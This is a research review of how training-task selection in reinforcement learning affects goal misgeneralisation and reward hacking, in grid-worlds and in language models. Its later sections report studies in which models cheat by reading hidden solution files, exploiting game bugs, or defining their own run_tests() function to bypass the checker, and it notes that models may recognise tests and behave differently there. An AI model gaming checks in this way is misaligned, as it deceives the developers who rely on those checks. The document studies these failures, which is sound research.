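ACCEL handled this environment well when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the regret estimate, not the objective. Mead and colleagues designed their regret score for a similar problem, mazes where the learner rarely needs a key, and it would be a natural one to try in a rerun of this experiment. *PACE* (2026) criticises existing scores more generally for correlating only weakly with how much the learner improves.

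### Can training include the levels that matter?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once a program has found them. When the starting mix contained none, level replay failed because it had none to find, and the standard version of ACCEL failed because its edits moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese. A version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese to a random square, also starting from this mix, filled its store with distinguishing levels and learned the right goal.

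This weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it. The researchers didn't have to know that the corner was the proxy, but someone had to write a generator that could move the cheese. If the designer never thinks of moving it, no selection method will find levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner.

Limited variety among the distinguishing levels may be less of a problem. In another test, these levels always had the cheese in a small region around the corner during training, and the researchers then evaluated the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes still learned to go for the cheese, while those trained with uniform sampling did badly for every region size.

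Generating levels freely can also destroy a regularity that the agent is supposed to use, as random editing did in the moss and lava mazes of Garcin and colleagues. In the corner maze, random editing destroys a regularity that the agent is not supposed to rely on. To a training algorithm, both are regularities in the levels. The mouse sees the whole maze, so it never needs the corner as a clue. But where the learner has to guess, somebody must decide which regularities will still hold in deployment.

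### Is the reward right in those levels?

The theorems also assume that the reward favours the true goal in distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual situations, where a reward function is more likely to be wrong.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training, and shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In one of its examples, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct. If a human reviewer supplies the verdicts, predicting correctness and predicting the reviewer's verdict give the same answer except where the reviewer is wrong, and there the reward favours predicting the verdict. An agent that reports the truth in those cases gets no reward where 1 was available, so its regret is as high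 as possible. Regret-based selection would keep choosing those cases and train the agent to agree with the reviewer.

Language-model training with checkable answers has a milder version of this problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that rewards for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, while rewards for code depend on a limited set of tests. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes minimising the worst-case regret over a range of possible relationships between the measured reward and the intended one. It suggests level replay as a way to do this in future work.

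### Learnability and easy-first order

Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how learnability relates to goal misgeneralisation. The 2026 follow-ups described here don't test this either, and none compares an easy-to-hard curriculum with other ways of choosing levels.

Choosing levels by learnability should prioritise distinguishing levels later than choosing by regret does. Suppose that early in training the mouse solves 60 per cent of levels with cheese in the corner and 2 per cent of the distinguishing levels, where the cheese is elsewhere. Learnability is 0.24 for the corner levels and about 0.02 for the distinguishing levels, whereas regret is about 0.4 and 0.98. Once the mouse solves 99 per cent of the corner levels, their learnability falls to 0.01, about half that of the distinguishing levels. Any distinguishing levels that the mouse never solves would still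 have a learnability of zero.

An easy-first rule based on success rates would delay the levels that distinguish between goals for the same reason. Whether this does lasting harm depends on whether the learner keeps the goal it adopts early in training.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that the wrong goal can come first even when distinguishing levels are common. They used a corner maze without inner walls, and in their main runs the cheese was in the corner on 40 per cent of levels and on a random square on the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to go to the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly. If the run shown in the paper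 had stopped after 2,000 updates, the mouse would have learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese.

Their explanation is that simpler policies win while data are scarce. For an idealised learner, they prove a formula for when a better but more complex policy takes over from a simpler one. Ignoring smaller terms, this happens after about n attempts, where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

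If distinguishing levels become ten times rarer, the difference in average regret between the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker shrinks tenfold, and n grows slightly more than tenfold. This fits the poor results of uniform sampling when these levels were a small share of the total, and suggests that a curriculum that makes them more common should make the switch happen earlier. The proof does not cover the training algorithms people use in practice, although the stages in the experiment matched its predictions.

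Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of order more directly. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained to reach a different object. Finally, Brown and Young put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent went to.

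The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90 per cent of unseen pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. Agents kept their preferences from the first training stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the objects in the two stages shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value redness more, and rings less, than if the cross had been blue. When the objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the agent's preferences considerably.

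Across all the agents, though, a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of stages.

These results don't show how training on easy levels first would affect the mouse. A preference for the corner might persist from the early levels, but reaching the cheese is rewarded in both stages, and shared features gained value in these experiments. The rewarded object also changed between Brown and Young's stages, whereas a curriculum changes the levels and keeps the reward the same.

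### Language models

No one appears to have repeated the grid-world experiments on a language model, but several results from 2026 are relevant. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closest. It trained language-model agents on factual questions and maths problems with tools such as web search and code execution. The researchers added superficial cues to the prompts that coincided with a particular tool in training but were unrelated to whether the task needed it. They then tested the agents on prompts that had the cue but did not need the tool, which are effectively distinguishing tasks. Needless tool calls rose by up to 39 per cent.

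This happened only when the agent had already learned to use the tool reliably, so an uneven training mix was not enough to cause it by itself. The researchers remedied the problem by changing the reward to account for whether a tool call was necessary. They did not try selecting tasks as a remedy.

A language model also brings associations from its earlier training on text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one agent always solved grid-worlds where it needed a key to open a door. But useless objects that looked like goals also affected its behaviour. The paper suggests that this is because keys usually mean progress in games. A mouse trained from scratch has no such associations, so a language model could need quite a different share of distinguishing tasks.

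Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that the choice of training tasks can strongly affect which of its existing behaviours a model adopts. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0, so the model now behaved as Alice, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

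They also analysed a mixture of fixed policies mathematically. If two policies earn the same top reward in training, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead for as long as a worse policy remains in the mixture. For the mouse, training without distinguishing levels can therefore widen any lead the corner-seeking policy had at the start.

The models were built to fail in this way, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such failures arise naturally. It does suggest a problem with assuming that training can include the situations that matter. If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is in real use, the situation that matters is deployment itself, which is hard to reproduce in training. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell test environments from real ones.

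Some things should be easier with language models, because solvable problems with a correct answer key don't require the estimate that failed in Keys and Chests. Updates could be harder to get, however, if a model follows the proxy so consistently that it fails every attempt at a task that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. The mouse, by contrast, moves partly at random, so it sometimes reaches the cheese.

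An experiment on the tool-use tasks could test whether the grid-world result extends to language models. Each model would earn a reward for a right answer, minus a small penalty for each tool call, and the researchers would vary the share of tasks with a misleading cue from 0.001 to 10 per cent. They would train several models with uniform sampling, regret, learnability and easy-first order, allow each the same number of attempts, and test them on new tasks with and without the cue. If regret-based selection kept needless calls low at shares where uniform sampling did not, the grid-world result would extend to language models in at least this case.

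Two further versions of the experiment would test its assumptions. In the first, the checker would give the wrong reward on some of the misleading tasks, to measure how many errors it takes before regret-based selection does worse than uniform sampling. In the second, one team would plant a cue, and another team would write the task generator and run the training without knowing what the cue was. Success in the second version would be much stronger evidence, because people who train language models for real use don't know which proxy goals their tasks contain.

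## What a learner picks up from tasks it can hardly solve

The mouse in the last section learned the wrong goal because the cheese was nearly always in the corner. A learner can also pick up bad habits from tasks that are too hard for it. It succeeds on them so rarely that training may have nothing to reinforce except a lucky guess or a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

### The weight of a single success

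After GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a group with n₊ right answers and n₋ wrong ones gets these scores, as Wang, Basu and colleagues show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026):

right answer: +√(n₋/n₊),  wrong answer: −√(n₊/n₋)

For a group of eight attempts this gives:

| Right answers | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer | Total weight on right answers |
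| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has less total weight in the update than one it solves half the time, but all of that weight falls on one answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the update then has no other successes to average over. When the model finds four right answers, they may share a sound method and differ in incidental details, which partly cancel out. When it finds only one, the update makes everything in that answer more likely, including any mistakes.

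Part of the extra weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, a lone success would score 0.875 and a success in an evenly split group 0.5, a ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this effect as a bias towards very easy and very hard problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the bias by skipping the division, but this may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters, GRPO and Dr. GRPO had almost identical averages over eight maths tests (34.24 and 34.23 per cent).

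### How often a rare success is a guess

Wang and colleagues split the success rate into two parts. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability p_r, and otherwise hits on it with probability p_g, then

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g

Suppose the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, so a blind guess is right 4.8 per cent of the time, and the model guesses whenever its reasoning fails. If its reasoning works half the time, about 95 per cent of its right answers come from reasoning. If its reasoning works 1 per cent of the time, only about one in six of its right answers comes from reasoning, and GRPO gives the lucky guesses the same high score as the reasoned answers.

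Many maths problems have answers that a learner can sometimes guess without solving them. In the MATH training set, 56 per cent of problems have an answer of some limited kind, such as a small whole number or a simple fraction, and always answering "2" would score 2.7 per cent. Such answers are more common among the easiest problems (69 per cent) than the hardest (46 per cent), so the answers to hard problems are somewhat harder to guess. But guesses make up a larger share of the successes on problems where reasoning seldom works.

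Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same score, whatever the rest of the group did, and scales the wrong answers' scores to balance. The small model's accuracy rose from 29.5 to 35.4 per cent on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56.6 to 53.6 per cent on a 500-problem MATH test, where most answers are harder to guess. Its average over the eight tests rose from 34.2 to 36.6 per cent. These results fit the idea that rare successes should be trusted less when answers are easy to guess, and perhaps more when they aren't. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes the likely symptom of learning from guesses, with accuracy rising on the training problems but stagnating on new ones.

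### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) reported what models learn from problems of each difficulty. The starting model attempted every MATH training problem eight times. Easy problems were those it always solved, hard problems were those it never solved, and the rest were medium. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each subset with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

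| Model | Untrained | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

After training on hard problems alone, the two Qwen models performed about as well as before. This is unsurprising, since most groups of attempts at these problems contain no success to learn from. The DeepSeek model did not improve with any of the subsets, so we can learn little from its results about the effect of difficulty.

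The paper also reports that training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set for both Qwen models. It defines "medium" in one place as excluding the easy problems and in another as covering every problem the model solved at least once. The table seems to use the broader definition, in which case its medium column already gives the results for easy and medium problems together.

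The advantage over training on the full set is small, at 0.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.0 for the larger. The paper gives two averages for the smaller model trained on all problems, 37.6 and 36.7, which differ by as much as the gain. The evidence that hard problems add little to training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that mixing them with other problems does harm.

### One problem at a time

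Harm is easier to see in the study's other experiment, which trained the smaller Qwen model on a single problem repeated throughout each run. The experiment covered ten problems of each difficulty. Before training, the model scored 64.0 per cent on the 500-problem MATH test.

| Training problem | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.3 | 65.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium | 67.3 | 64.6 | 72.0 |
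| Hard | 63.5 | 48.0 | 71.4 |

All the easy and medium problems helped at least a little. The model never solved three of the hard problems, and training on them barely changed it. It learned to solve the other seven hard problems almost every time. Four of those raised its test score by 2 to 7 points, and three lowered it by 2 to 16.

The problem classed as hard that raised the score most was probably not hard, since the model already solved it 43 per cent of the time when training began. It had most likely failed all eight screening attempts by bad luck, which happens about 1 per cent of the time at that success rate. But two other hard problems, with starting success rates near zero, still raised the score by 6.2 and 3.6 points.

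One harmful problem asked for an angle in a diagram with two parallel lines, a right angle and an angle of 130 degrees. A rewarded attempt gave the answer, 40, without any working. The model may have just subtracted 90 from 130. Over 58 updates, the average length of the model's answers to test questions fell from 511 tokens to 46. Its accuracy fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent on the MATH test and from 30.7 to 21.9 per cent on a set of olympiad problems. The answers became short before the accuracy dropped, so a sudden fall in length could be an early warning.

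Other problems were hard because the answer key or the checker was wrong. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the model must work out how much he spends in total. The key gives 41 dollars, which is the cost of a single day. The model correctly answered 574 dollars and got no reward. Only a response that misreads the question can earn the reward, and GRPO would give the first such response a score of 2.65.

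### What changed inside the model

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, such as a phrase that introduces a conclusion. They trained the autoencoder on the model trained on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on each subset. They scored each feature by how much more it responded to words typical of reasoning than to other words.

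Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to direct calculation and short answers, while training on medium problems strengthened features linked to checking a proof, deriving a step and stating a conclusion. Hard problems brought out 35 new features, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones, but they also suppressed more existing reasoning features than either. Several of the features that hard problems strengthened responded to surface details, such as the letters that name points in a geometry problem.

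This matches the single-problem results, in which the effects of hard problems varied the most, from large gains to severe losses. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a feature that responds to the word "therefore" may not be part of the reasoning, and an autoencoder trained on one model may describe another less well.

### Finished models cheat more on harder tasks

A model can also earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted such flaws in text games so that a program could detect every use of them. The model could read a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code.

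One study varied the difficulty of three games over five levels. At harder levels, Wordle allowed fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi had more disks, and the 15-puzzle started from a more thoroughly shuffled position. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each version ten times. In most combinations of model and game, the model cheated more often as the game got harder. Ten games per model on each version is too few to trust any single figure, but the trend was fairly consistent.

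Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found the same tendency on 89 realistic programming and system tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task, so hard tasks may also have given models more time to come across the hidden files. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, since half of the first cheating attempts came in the first quarter of a run.

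*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) kept the available exploits the same and made the honest work two to ten times more complex. Cheating increased for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent of runs for OpenAI's o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated less on difficult programming problems than on simple ones, probably because the exploits were also harder to carry out. Cheating seems to depend on how hard the honest solution is compared with the exploit.

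All these experiments tested models after training, so they show when a model uses a flaw but not whether training on hard tasks makes it more inclined to do so.

Thaman also compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. This result links reinforcement learning to cheating, but the models' later training differed in more than one respect, and the comparison does not vary the difficulty of the training tasks.

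### Training on harder problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model wrote its own function with that name, that function replaced the real check, and a wrong program could earn full reward.

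One experiment compared three training sets of 992 problems each. The untrained model's average score was 20 per cent on the hard set, 38 on the medium set and 49 on the easy one. Ten models were trained on each set, with 16 attempts per problem, and a run counted as mainly cheating if exploits came to outnumber correct answers. All ten runs on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Cheating also took hold about 70 updates later on the easy set, and the final models solved about 4 per cent more of the same test problems than those trained on the hard set. Doubling the easy runs from 400 to 800 updates hardly changed the results, so the easy set did more than delay cheating.

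The delay is the best supported of these findings. With ten runs per set, a split at least as uneven as ten runs against six would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The "easy" set was also not very easy, since the model failed about half of its attempts.

Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers compete with exploits. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If one of 16 attempts uses the exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit scores √15, or about 3.87. If eight of the others give correct answers instead, the exploit scores √(7/9), or about 0.88.

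On this account, ending with hard problems should be risky even for a model that began with easy ones. *SimHack* (2026) reports that an easy-to-hard order led to cheating sooner than many other orders did, and suggests that honest successes had become too rare in the later stages to compete with cheating. More attempts per problem also made cheating start earlier, because extra attempts help a model find the exploit as well as rare honest solutions.

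The comparison of the three sets covered one loophole and one small model, which did not write out its reasoning. A next step would be to compare uniform sampling, learnability, regret and easy-to-hard order on a single pool of training problems, with an exploit that is equally simple on every problem. Tests on new tasks with a different loophole would then show whether the models had learned one trick or a general tendency to cheat.

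### The cost of leaving hard problems out

The problems that a model hardly ever solves include the ones that could teach it something new, so dropping them all as a precaution can limit what it learns. The May 2026 study compared training on problems that the starting model had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts, where more attempts let in harder problems. Average scores rose as the filter loosened, from 34.3 to 34.9 to 38.1 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 44.4 to 44.7 to 47.6 per cent for the larger one. Some of the last increase is noise, since three extra correct answers on AIME's 30 problems account for 2 of the smaller model's 3.2 points.

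A stricter filter removes more lucky guesses, but it also removes more problems on which the model is making real progress. Suppose the model can only guess at one problem and is right 5 per cent of the time, while it truly solves a second problem one time in eight. A rule that requires at least one success in eight attempts keeps the first problem 34 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent. If the rule requires at least two successes, the figures fall to 6 and 26 per cent.

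The value of a rare success depends on what the checker verifies. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) argues that GRPO reinforces rare correct solutions too little because it mostly strengthens what the model already tends to write. In formal theorem proving, a bonus for unlikely correct proofs improved results when the model had many attempts. A proof checker verifies every step, which largely removes the concern that a rare success is just a lucky final answer.

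Where the checker sees only the final answer, another option is to make hard problems easier to solve with correct reasoning. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that giving the model part of a solution turned a substantial share of its unsolved problems into ones it could learn from. The May 2026 study instead reversed its hard problems by replacing a number in the question with an unknown, giving the original answer and asking for the missing number. The smaller Qwen model averaged 36.9 per cent after training on these versions, about the same as after training on all the original problems (36.7) and well above its average after training on the hard problems in their original form (30.9). The 30.9 result matches the untrained model's score on every test, so it may be a copying error, but a separate result of 31.9 for hard problems supports the same conclusion.
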